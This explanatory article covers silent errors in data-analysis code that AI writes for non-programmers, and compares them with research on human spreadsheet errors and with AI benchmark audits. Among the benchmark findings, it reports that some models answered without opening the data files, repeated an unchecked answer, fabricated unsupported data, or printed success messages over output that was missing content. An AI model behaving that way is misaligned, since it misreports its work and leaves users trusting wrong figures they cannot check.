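# Silent errors in data analysis code written by AI for people who do not program

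## What a silent error is and where it can enter

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT now analyze data for people who cannot program. The user uploads a spreadsheet or two, asks a question in ordinary English, and gets back a number, a chart or a written report. To produce the answer, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and a computer runs it. Such programs are one form of analysis code, the instructions that turn data files into results; SQL database queries and spreadsheet formulas are others. Faulty analysis code sometimes stops with an error message. A silent error occurs when the code instead runs to the end and delivers a wrong result that looks just like a right one. A user who cannot read the code has little to help them spot such an error.

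Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that, in a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, 46% of those whose work includes analyzing data use AI for it. This group includes programmers. About 7% of all respondents said AI now does most or all of some data analysis that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Across the ten work tasks in the survey, workers kept 66% of what AI produced unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI points out that light editing does not measure quality. People would also leave a wrong figure unchanged if they didn't notice the error. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which used another national survey, found that workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but that fewer than half do so within most of them.

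People outside programming have also started using Codex, which OpenAI first built for writing software. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth of them were knowledge workers, who used it mainly for tasks such as reports and spreadsheets.

### Two files and a question

Take a shop whose owner wants to know which region sold more last quarter and what the average customer spent. The shop and its figures are fictional, and small enough to check by hand. The owner has two files. One lists orders:

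| customer | amount |
|---|---|
| 0101 | 100 |
| 0101 | 200 |
| 0102 | 300 |
| 0103 | 400 |
| 0104 | 500 |
| 0105 | 600 |
| 0106 | 700 |

The seven orders come to 2,800. The other file lists customers:

| customer | region |
|---|---|
| 0101 | North |
| 0102 | North |
| 0103 | South |
| 0104 | South |
| 0104 | South |
| 0105 | |

Each file holds a table in which every row is one record and every column is one kind of fact about it. Each row in the orders file is an order, and each row in the customers file should be a customer. The question about regions requires both files, because the orders file has the amounts and the customers file has the regions. The customer number appears in both, so it serves as the key, the column that shows which rows belong together. Combining two tables by matching their keys is called a merge or a join.

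The customers file has flaws common in real files. Customer 0104 appears twice, 0105 has no region, and 0106, who placed the largest order, is missing. Customer 0101 appears twice in the orders file, but that is not an error, since one person may order twice. The owner sees at once that only the repeat of 0104 is a mistake, but both are repeated numbers in the data, and how a program handles them depends on its code.

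### From upload to report

The University of Maine System's guide *ChatGPT* describes what happens after a user uploads a file. ChatGPT first reads several rows to identify the column names, data types and general shape. When the user asks a question, ChatGPT writes Python code, runs it in an isolated environment and returns the result in the conversation. Later questions can build on the earlier work. The user can see the code by selecting View Analysis when that option appears.

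For the shop, the model might first write a few lines of code that open both files and print their first rows. Using that output, it writes code that merges the tables on the customer number and then adds up the amounts for each region. The code returns two numbers, and the model writes the paragraph that the owner reads.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle formally. The environment consists of the data files and the interpreter, the program that runs the Python code. The model acts by writing code, and the interpreter returns an "observation", which is either whatever the code printed or an error message. The model has no other view of the data. If 10,000 rows go in and the code prints five, the model receives only those five, and anything it tells the owner about the rest depends on the code having worked as intended.

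An agent is a language model that repeats this cycle for several steps without waiting for a new prompt each time. OpenAI says in *How agents are transforming work* (2026) that agents can work on their own for minutes or hours. It estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of a sample of individual Codex users had given the tool at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. The estimate is rough because a language model made it. Longer jobs produce more intermediate results that nobody looks at.

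On its help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, OpenAI advises users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. Someone who cannot read Python can follow only part of that advice. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT may choose a method that does not match what the user had in mind, and that a file can upload successfully but still be too large or too badly structured for a complete analysis. Either problem can occur without an error message.

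### Loud errors and silent ones

A loud error is a failure that stops the program or produces a visible error message. For example, if the model's code looks up a column named "region" in the orders table and the file has no such column, Python stops and prints a KeyError, a message that names the missing column. Loud errors take time to fix, but they seldom mislead anyone, because the program produces no figure to paste into a report.

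Qiu and colleagues compare a loud error with a silent one. In the loud case, an agent assumed that a file had a column named "dataset", and its first attempt ended in a KeyError. In the silent case, an agent had to draw a map of proposed roads with a 5.5 km risk zone shaded in pink. The code ran and returned the message "Successfully saved", but the saved picture did not include the pink zone.

People tend to trust messages like that more than they should. The model often wrote the line that prints them, and that line runs as long as the earlier lines don't crash. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in apps that AI builds for people who do not program. In its example, a shopper enters a promotional code and the screen shows "Discount applied!", but the program neither saves nor displays the lower total.

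The interpreter reports no error because it checks only whether it can carry out each instruction, for example whether a file exists or a column has the given name. It doesn't check whether the code answers the shop's question, so code that adds up the wrong column will still run. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists what a model has to decide to turn a question into code: which source to use, how much of it to include, what the fields mean, and how to define the statistic. Code can run without an error even when one of these decisions is wrong.

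In one of their cases, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, so the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of the required five. A reader who expected five rows would notice, but the error is still silent because the term refers to the missing warning, not to how hard the mistake is to see.

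Python could not refuse all such operations, because they are sometimes correct. A clothing shop that wants a list of every size in every color needs to pair each size with each color. One of the sample prompts from the University of Maine System is a request for ChatGPT to merge two files on the student number and show the students who appear in both. In that case, the rows without a match should be dropped. Whether a lost row is a mistake depends on what the user wanted, which the interpreter has no access to.

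The absence of an error message means even less when an agent writes and runs the code. When a step fails with an error message, the agent reads the message, rewrites the code and tries again. Qiu and colleagues regard many of these failures as a necessary part of finding out what a file contains, which seems right, but the user may never hear of them. An agent may have had ten crashes or none before producing a report that shows no errors, and any errors that remain will mostly be ones that never triggered a message.

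A loud error can also become a silent one. Programmers often write a fallback, which is code that substitutes a default or invented value when a step fails, so that the program keeps running. For example, a program may treat an amount it cannot read as zero and add that to the total instead of stopping. This is sensible in some programs but usually a bad choice in a sales report.

Every stage of the job has its own version of the problem:

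| Stage | What would stop the program | What would pass without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the question | Nothing, since no code has run yet | The code answers a slightly different question |
| Loading the files | The file is missing | The program reads only part of the file |
| Merging | One table has no key column | Rows vanish or multiply |
| Calculating | The code misspells the name of a function | The formula uses the wrong column |
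| Writing the report | The program cannot save the document | A sentence misstates a correct figure |

### Errors of omission

Some silent errors are omission errors, in which every number shown is correct but something that belongs in the result is missing. In another case from Yan and colleagues, an agent combined tables with an inner merge, which keeps only the rows whose key appears in both. The merge succeeded, but one year of data disappeared from the result. A left merge, the common alternative, keeps every row of the first table, matched or not. In the shop's data, an inner merge of orders and customers would drop the order from customer 0106, who has no row in the customers file.

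The term "silent error" comes from research on spreadsheets that people build by hand. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) divides the mistakes that make a final figure wrong into mechanical, logic and omission errors. Mechanical errors include typing a wrong number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. Logic errors are choosing the wrong calculation or writing the right one incorrectly. Omission errors are leaving out something the model needs, often because the builder never thought of it. These categories describe how a mistake arose, while "loud" and "silent" describe whether it showed, so a mistake can be labeled both ways. For example, a formula that points at the wrong cell is a mechanical error, but it usually gives no more warning than a missing formula.

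Omissions are the hardest of these for people to catch. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1984 study in which Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving mathematical problems and recorded 327 errors. Six in ten were execution errors, such as incorrect calculations, and the students caught 83% of those without prompting. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors, and the students caught none of them. Among the errors that remained, skipped steps accounted for 29%, the same share as execution errors.

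Those students did mathematics by hand and checked their own work, so the percentages will not carry over to a report that a language model wrote, but the reason behind them probably will. A reader can doubt a wrong number on the page, but the shop's owner would have to remember that customer 0106 exists to notice the omission.

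## How often spreadsheets made by people are wrong

Without a language model, the shop owner would work out sales by region in a spreadsheet or ask someone else to. The fair comparison for AI-written analysis is therefore a spreadsheet made by a person, and these contain many mistakes. Researchers have measured how many through field audits, in which an expert inspects spreadsheets that an organization uses, and laboratory experiments, in which volunteers build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so the researchers can count every mistake.

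### What field audits found

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected the early field audits of spreadsheets in his 2000 paper. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) reviewed each one again and added later audits in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*. The auditors included academics such as Davies and Ikin, the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, and Ray Butler, who checked spreadsheets for the UK tax authority.

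| Auditor and year | Spreadsheets | Method, or what counted as an error | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | Serious errors only | 21% |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | Errors that raised the tax due | 11% |
| Cragg and King, 1993 | 20 | One auditor, about two hours per file | 25% |
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | Three people inspected it cell by cell | 100% |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Results off by at least 5% | 91% |
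| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | Major errors only | 91% |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | Rebuilt each model in other software | 100% |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | Errors that raised the tax due | 86% |
| Clermont and colleagues, 2002 | 3 | Included risky practices | 100% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | Issues raised on a first version | 100% |

The older audits found errors in a far smaller share of spreadsheets. Panko's 2000 paper reports errors in 24% of all 367 spreadsheets audited up to then, but in 91% of the 54 audited in 1997 or later. He attributes the difference to method, since most of the older auditors used techniques that were unlikely to catch even half of the errors.

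Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Davies and Ikin found major errors in four of 19 spreadsheets (21%), but only five had no errors of any kind, so counting every error would raise the rate to 74%. Butler's 273 tax spreadsheets make up three quarters of Panko's sample, and Butler reported only errors large enough to require an additional payment. A mistake that led a business to pay too much tax would not have counted.

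The choice of spreadsheets probably affects the error rate too. According to Powell and colleagues, Butler used the same procedure in 1992 and 2000, but the share of spreadsheets in which he found errors rose from 11% to 86%. The 2000 audit covered only seven spreadsheets, though, and auditors rarely report what kind of spreadsheets they picked.

Panko gives a total of 367 spreadsheets, but the seven audits in his table add up to 347. The difference of 20 matches the size of Cragg and King's audit, which the table leaves out, and the rate is 24% with either total.

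### The figure of 94%

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled 85 inspections that took several days per spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets, the figure people quote most often. A 2024 press item, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors*, attributes the figure to a recent study led by Pak-Lok Poon. But Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, reviewed the literature and audited no spreadsheets. Their introduction cites two earlier publications for the 94%.

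Powell and colleagues had already criticized a slightly different version of this average, which covered 88 spreadsheets and put the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that are wrong, at 5.2%. They objected that three of the seven sources were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about what they counted as an error or how they looked for it. Their strongest objection concerns Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets, which were models for financing large projects. The 6.9% of formulas that Lawrence and Lee reported were "issues" that auditors raised with the developers on a first version, and some may have been only questions. The developers then revised each model six times on average.

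Leaving those 30 spreadsheets out lowers the share with errors only from 94% to 91%, but it cuts the cell error rate from 5.2% to about 1.3%. Even the lower rate may overstate the number of wrong figures, because Clermont and colleagues flagged 1,832 cells but found a wrong number in only 241. But auditors also miss errors, which lowers the measured rate. Powell and colleagues concluded that nobody could give managers a reliable figure, although no study of actual spreadsheets had found errors to be rare.

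### Errors in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the argument about definitions because the right answer is known in advance. Panko's 2000 paper covers about a thousand people, most of whom built spreadsheets of only 25 to 50 cells. Even so, 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error. His 2016 paper gives an average cell error rate of 3.9%, from 14 experiments in which 967 people worked alone.

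Before testing, programmers make errors about as often as people building spreadsheets. In four large collections of industry software inspections, 1.9% to 3.7% of lines had errors. Panko concludes that the problem is human attention rather than spreadsheet software. In one experiment, students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience did not make significantly fewer errors than beginners. Working in groups helped more, with undergraduates in groups of three getting 1.0% of cells wrong, compared with 4.6% for those working alone on the same kind of task.

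The wording of a task also affects the errors people make. In an experiment by Panko and Sprague, people had to work out the cost of building a wall, and the instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. That makes 48 hours of labor, but someone who forgets the size of the crew gets 24. Omissions made up 53% of all errors, and nearly all the omissions came from leaving out one of the three numbers.

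Powell and colleagues warn against applying error rates from laboratory studies to real offices. A laboratory volunteer builds a small spreadsheet once and never uses it again, whereas a team may build a company's spreadsheet over months and use it every week. This gives people more chances to notice errors, but also more chances to introduce them.

Some operations are much riskier than writing a formula. In a user study for *Kale* (2026), a spreadsheet system meant to make operations such as sorting safer, people using ordinary Sheets made between 30% and 83% of the possible mistakes on four of the five risks tested. The paper compares these rates with Panko's 3.9%, but the study counted errors per task, on tasks built around known risks, while Panko's figure is an average over all kinds of cells.

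### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

A cell error rate of 3.9% may sound tolerable, but a final figure usually depends on many cells. Call the rate *e*, and suppose that the figure depends on *n* formula cells. Each cell is right with probability 1 − *e*. If mistakes are independent, so that a mistake in one cell makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, all *n* cells are right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is then:

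1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 1% of cells contain errors, the chance of at least one error in 100 cells is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table also includes the rate from Butler's 2000 audit (0.4%) and the laboratory average.

| Cell error rate | 25 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

Real spreadsheets can be far larger. Panko cites a census of 65,806 spreadsheets on the servers of two organizations. The spreadsheets averaged more than 4,000 formulas each, but most of those formulas were probably copies of others, and the assumption that errors are independent does not hold for copied formulas.

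Suppose the shop's owner builds the regional report by hand. It needs seven formulas to look up the customer's region for each order, two to add up North and South, and one to calculate the average spent per customer. The owner would write the lookup once and copy it down the column, so all seven copies are right or wrong together. That leaves four separate formulas and, at an error rate of 3.9% per formula, a 15% chance of at least one error. Typing all ten formulas separately would raise that chance to 33%, but a mistake in the copied lookup makes it wrong for every order.

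Errors also cluster in particular spreadsheets. Clermont and colleagues audited three spreadsheets from one company and found cell error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. When a few spreadsheets hold most of the errors, using the average rate in the formula overstates how many spreadsheets contain an error.

### Errors that change the answer

The formula also treats every error alike, whether or not it affects a figure that anyone uses. In 2007 Powell, Lawson and Baker published an audit that measured the effects of errors. Five organizations contributed five spreadsheets each. Two researchers independently examined every spreadsheet, then discussed their findings with the person who had built it. They corrected each error and recorded how much the affected result changed.

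*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) reproduces results for 25 spreadsheets, which had 381 issues between them. Of these issues, 117 were errors, and correcting 70 of the errors changed a result. Sixteen of the spreadsheets had at least one error, and 11 had an error that changed a result.

The largest of those errors changed a figure by $110 million, or 137%, in a workbook that had only seven errors. Another workbook had 44 errors, more than any other, but its largest error was $0.22 million. The number of errors in a workbook is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do. Professional spreadsheet auditors whom Panko interviewed in 2003 estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets had "serious" errors, which also suggests this.

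Five of the nine error-free spreadsheets came from one small consulting company whose culture, according to the researchers, "demands excellence". Croll calculates that five error-free files in a row would be very unlikely by chance and suspects that the company tested them thoroughly. But the company volunteered the files and may have sent its best work.

The 11 out of 25, or 44%, is probably the most useful baseline for AI-written analysis, because it comes from finished work in real use and includes only errors that changed a result. However, the sample is small, the files were volunteered, and the auditors may have missed errors. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) looked at the same team's audit of 50 spreadsheets, on which inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours per file. The inspectors did not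 talk to the people who had built the files. Aurigemma and Panko suspect the inspectors could not recognize a formula that was written correctly but calculated the wrong thing.

### How people test their own spreadsheets

Between 2005 and 2006, researchers at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business asked almost 1,600 spreadsheet users about their habits. According to the Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage*, 24% always tested the spreadsheets they or others created, 17% never did, and the rest "usually" or "sometimes" did. More than nine in ten described themselves as having at least extensive experience.

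The most common way respondents checked spreadsheets was to "use common sense" (67%). Fewer than half tried extreme values (46%), examined formulas individually (46%) or asked whether the results were plausible (43%), and 38% checked selected cells with a calculator. Among those who estimated how much of their time they spent on testing, more than four in five put it at 10% or less. According to Aurigemma and Panko, software companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, and cut errors from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.2% before shipping. Spreadsheets, by contrast, go into use with almost as many errors as they had when they were first built.

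Aurigemma and Panko attribute this to spreadsheet errors being silent. Programmers learn that they need to test when their programs crash, but people may never find out that a number in a spreadsheet is wrong. People also underestimate their own mistakes. In an experiment from Panko's 2000 paper, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one.

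Inspecting a spreadsheet catches only some of its errors. In nine experiments covered by Panko's 2016 paper, more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found an average of 60% of the errors. Most researchers plant the errors for such experiments, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets in which students had made 97 errors of their own. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors.

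Two checking tools, Excel's Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional, flagged almost no errors. Five students ran both tools on the same files and recorded five useful flags out of a possible 970. In 84% of cases, the builder had planned the wrong calculation and entered it as planned, so the cell contained nothing unusual for a tool to detect.

That result conflicts with the audit of 50 business spreadsheets, in which automated tools located most of the errors that the auditors reported. The student study tested only the tools' flagging features, not the maps of a spreadsheet's structure that revealed 43% of the errors in the audit. Another possible explanation, from Aurigemma and Panko, is that the auditors missed many of the errors that tools cannot detect. Neither study can settle this, because nobody knew the true number of errors in the business spreadsheets.

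In a 2000 paper, Panko sharply criticizes the habit of glancing over results to see whether they look reasonable. He calls it a "whiskey cure", after the popular home remedy that does nothing for a cold. He still thinks people should do it, as long as they also check in other ways.

### Failures that made the news

For two decades, the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has kept a list of spreadsheet errors damaging enough to reach the newspapers. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the list, added recent cases, and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 by cause. They used ChatGPT for a rough first grouping and then checked each case by hand. Ordinary slips caused 71 of the incidents, with 35 due to wrong formulas or logic, 19 to data entry, and 17 to mistakes in moving or rearranging data. Another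 32 did not necessarily involve a wrong figure. In some of these, for example, someone shared a workbook without realizing that it held personal data in hidden rows.

We cannot tell from these numbers how often spreadsheets fail because, as Thorne and Collins point out, the list contains only failures that somebody noticed, traced to a spreadsheet and reported. It leaves out errors that people caught in time and errors that nobody ever caught, and for silent errors the second group may be the larger one. The cases are more useful for learning where mistakes can enter the work and how people eventually found them.

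The simplest errors happen during data entry. In early 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund disclosed that it had lost about $92 million. According to the *Financial Times* report that Thorne and Collins cite, someone had entered one wrong date when calculating the benchmark the fund has to follow. Almost thirty years earlier, an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and so recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain. As a result, the fund promised its shareholders a dividend that it later had to cancel.

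In 2020, a data-loading error led Public Health England, the agency that reported England's Covid-19 cases, to leave 15,841 of them out of the daily figures for September 25 to October 2. The agency discovered the error on the night of Friday, October 2, according to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*. It later explained that some files of positive results had exceeded the maximum size, UKAuthority reported. A committee letter published by UK Parliament cites reports that developers had used XLS, an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows per sheet.

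Once the templates ran out of rows, they stopped taking in new cases, and the agency solved the problem by splitting the data into smaller files, according to The Conversation. Everyone who had tested positive still received the result, according to the Washington Examiner's *Technical error leads to nearly 16,000 unreported UK coronavirus cases* (2020). But Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* (2020) reported that tracing of their contacts started late. This was an omission error on a national scale, and nothing in the published totals showed that thousands of people were missing.

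Excel can also corrupt data that it loads in full. For example, it converts the gene name SEPT1 to the date September 1. Thorne and Collins report that Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta checked 35,175 Excel files published alongside scientific papers and found corrupted gene names throughout the literature. In 2020 the body that names human genes renamed some of them to avoid the problem, but a follow-up study still found the errors.

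Other errors happen when people move data. In 2003 a trader at the Canadian power company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste mistake that misaligned the company's bids for power contracts. The bids were binding, so noticing the error didn't help, and it cost $24 million. In 2026 one row shifted in the Excel file behind California's education payments, and Sutter County, which should have got $25 million, ended up with about $105 million. The county noticed and returned the extra $80 million, according to the *Sacramento Bee*. It might have taken much longer to notice a small shortfall.

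Calculation errors are harder to spot from the outside. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan suffered large trading losses in the London Whale affair. A spreadsheet model that measured the risk of the trades divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the trades look safer than they were. The bank described the error in its own inquiry, published in January 2013. The inquiry also found that the bank had approved the model under pressure, and that staff kept it running by copying and pasting data by hand.

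In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that tied public debt above 90% of GDP to sharply lower economic growth. Governments cited it to justify spending cuts. One of their averages left out five countries because the range in the formula stopped too early. Other researchers also disputed their methods. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin described the formula mistake in a critique after they had obtained the original spreadsheet and could see the formula.

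## How often analyses written by AI are wrong without showing it

Researchers who test AI on data analysis usually establish the right answers first, as in the laboratory experiments with people, and then count how often the AI reaches them. Most of these tests, called benchmarks, measure only how often the AI is wrong. Few researchers have gone back through the failures to check whether the wrong answers looked right.

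### How a test is built and scored

A data-analysis benchmark consists of files, questions about them and an answer key. The shop example would make a small one. An agent would receive the two files and be asked how much each region sold, and the answer key would list 600 for North and 900 for South. The other 1,300 came from customers 0105 and 0106, whose region the files do not give.

A short program then compares the agent's answer with the key. The errors it can catch depend on the question. If the task asked only which region sold more, "South" would earn full marks even if the code had counted customer 0104's order twice and got 1,400.

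KramaBench has 104 tasks from six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire research. The agent has to find the relevant files in a large collection before calculating anything. *OGDA* (2026) describes the scoring. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and all tasks count equally. Answers that must be an exact number or word are marked right or wrong, while approximate numbers score higher the closer they are to the correct value. Lists are scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that were listed). A program grades 94 of the tasks, and a language model grades the other ten.

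Open-ended requests need a different method, in which experts write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. Under the strictest rule, an attempt fails if it misses a single criterion.

To make the answer key for *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) reliable, finance experts built complete workbooks from company filings and other business data. They then removed parts or inserted errors and wrote instructions for the AI to follow. Two other experts solved each task without seeing the original, and the team revised any task on which the solutions differed.

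### The audit of 580 failed runs

DS-STAR is an agent that studies each file before it starts and checks its plan repeatedly as it works. In September 2026, Yan and colleagues reported its results on 1,054 tasks: the 104 from KramaBench, 500 from DA-Code (cleaning data, exploring it and training prediction models) and 450 from DABStep (questions about financial data). DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. The error was silent in 405 of those failures (69.8%), and DS-STAR delivered nothing in another 84.

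The 69.8% applies only to failures, and the shop's owner would not know whether the report in hand was one of them. A more useful measure is the share of delivered answers that are silently wrong. DS-STAR delivered 970 answers, which is 1,054 minus 84, so the share is:

405 ÷ 970 = 41.8%

A user would therefore have received a wrong answer with no sign of an error about two times in five. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because Yan and colleagues examined only runs that scored zero. An incomplete list would usually have received partial credit, so it would not have been counted.

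They sorted the silent errors into five categories:

- **Wrong scope or selection**, such as using the wrong rows or files. This was the most common category, at 17.6% of delivered answers.
- **Wrong transformation**, meaning a mistake in reshaping or combining data, as in the merge that produced 25 rows instead of five. These made up 12.4%.
- **Wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data.** These three categories together account for the remaining 11.8%.

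All these figures come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is cheap and much weaker than the strongest models. Running DS-STAR on 104 KramaBench tasks cost $3.47 in total. The software around the model also matters. With a checking system that Yan and colleagues built, the same model's share of silently wrong answers fell to 28.1%.

Difficulty mattered even more. DS-STAR answered 86.1% of DABStep's easy questions correctly, but only 22.8% of the hard ones, which make up 84% of the benchmark.

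### Newer models and human experts on the same test

KramaBench is unusual because its creators also gave the tasks to human experts, who scored about 77%. DS-STAR scored 48% on the same benchmark. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for seven models, each working as a simple agent that could write Python and SQL, open files and search.

| Who answered | Reported by | KramaBench score |
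|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sourati and colleagues, October 2026 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | same | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | same | 79% |
| Human experts | Yan and colleagues, September 2026, from the benchmark's own study | 77% |
| DA-Agent with GPT-5.6 Luna | same September paper | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | October paper | 50% |
| DS-STAR with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | September paper | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | October paper | 37% |
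| GPT-5.5 | October paper | 22% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | October paper | 21% |

Scores have risen quickly. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (February 2026) compared its own system, which scored 44.8%, with one using Claude 3.7, which scored 50.0%. By October the best model scored five points higher than the experts.

That lead amounts to about five tasks, and the experts took the test in an earlier study, possibly under different conditions. The tasks may also have been in newer models' training data. Yan and colleagues included the older GPT-4.1 mini in their experiments for this reason. The experts also found parts of the test hard, scoring 100% on the biomedical tasks but only 58% on archaeology.

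GPT-5.5's 22% arose because it answered 89% of the KramaBench tasks without opening any file, although its instructions told it to calculate from the data. Across all seven models and five benchmarks, the answer was right in 6.7% of the 1,247 runs that used no tool, compared with 43.5% of the runs that did. The two groups had different mixes of models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of looking at the data.

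GPT-5.4 sometimes did the same. In one case, it opened the right file and correctly answered "São Paulo". But when the researchers gave it a description naming that file and told it to verify values there, it repeatedly answered "Lima" without opening anything.

GPT-5.4 does not reason before answering by default. With reasoning set to medium, it answered without opening the files on 8% of KramaBench tasks instead of 24%, and its score rose from 37% to 72%. GPT-5.5 still skipped the files on 78% of tasks with reasoning set to high. These results come from the researchers' own agent, and GPT-5.5 may open files far more often inside ChatGPT.

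The three strongest models nearly always inspected the data. Across the five benchmarks, which also include questions that require documents and web searches, they failed in 28% to 38% of runs. In 18% to 20% of runs they inspected the data but still gave a wrong value, and in another 7% to 15% they used only some of the sources they needed. These rates are probably the closest available estimate of how often leading models are silently wrong on hard tasks, though some of the wrong answers may have included a warning.

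### Correct entries that hide missing ones

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) presents a benchmark of 70 requests that professionals in 13 fields wrote about complete workbooks and CSV files (plain-text tables), which hold 2.18 million filled cells between them. The rubrics contain 791 criteria. Unlike KramaBench, this benchmark gives no partial credit, so an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

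The paper appeared in November 2026, with September results for 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Each attempt could take up to an hour. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

One of the published tasks shows why complete answers are hard to get. A property professional asked for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a clause that lets someone end a lease early. Nine tenancies qualified. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, correctly listed six but missed the three that qualified only because of a tenant's break clause. Those three were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them.

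This was an omission error, so checking the six entries would not have revealed it. The scoring method decides how bad such an answer looks. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 6 out of 9, or 67%, so an F1 score would be:

2 × (1 × 0.67) ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 0.8

Scoring lists this way would give the answer 80% credit, while the strict rule would give it none. The strict rule seems more accurate for a landlord planning next year's income.

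Other attempts failed in similar ways. In a medical data dictionary, GPT-6 Astra found only three of the eight codes that record whether a patient is housebound. In another task, it recommended two products as ready when only one was cleared. It also said the workbook did not show who was handling a pending certification, but that information was on another sheet. A false statement that something is missing may be worse than an incomplete list because it discourages the reader from looking.

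These pass rates don't measure how often AI models fail at ordinary work. Garre and colleagues had each professional start from a workflow in which leading AI models had already failed, so the tasks are hard for models by design. The strict rule also counts an answer as failed even if it has only one small omission.

Pass rates in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) depend heavily on the scoring rule. The benchmark has 130 longer tasks in healthcare and finance, each with a short request and a folder of documents. Claude Opus 5.5 led in September 2026, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts under the strict rule. When an attempt had to meet only 90% of the criteria, those rates rose to 62.4% and 58.3%.

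The looser rule also has a flaw, because an attempt can pass under it despite making the one mistake that matters. In a finance task, someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The agent has to say whether anything should stop the fund's reports from going to the client. An attempt that finds the error but gives the wrong advice about when to release the reports could still meet 95% of the criteria.

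### Building and repairing whole workbooks

In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, a task requires changing almost 600 cells on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, got 77.2% of those cells right but only 34.89% of whole tasks. A task counts as right only if every cell in the workbook matches the experts' version, including cells the model should not have changed.

In the tasks that involve filling in a template, Opus 4.6 got 92% of cells right and completed 52.6% of the tasks, each of which had about 66 cells to change. If every cell had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have completed only about 0.4% of them (0.92⁶⁶). The model's errors cluster, as people's do, so it finishes many workbooks perfectly and makes many mistakes in others. A user who gets a few good workbooks therefore has weaker grounds for trusting the next one than they might expect from the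 92% accuracy.

Repairing a faulty workbook was harder still. Opus 4.6 was not told what kind of errors the workbook contained or where they were, and it fixed all of them in only 12% of tasks. This suggests that handing one AI's spreadsheet to another may not be a reliable way to correct it, although Opus 4.6 is now several versions old.

Newer models have trouble building workbooks from scratch. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 financial modeling tasks. To pass, a workbook must have correct results and meet nearly all of the criteria for qualities such as layout, documentation and error checks. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

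That figure is low largely because of the rules on presentation. Judged on accuracy alone, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, and the most accurate of more than 20 agents got 59% of the medium and harder ones right. The best result on the hardest group was 45%. To count as accurate, a workbook has to answer every question in its task correctly, and one task has 130 questions.

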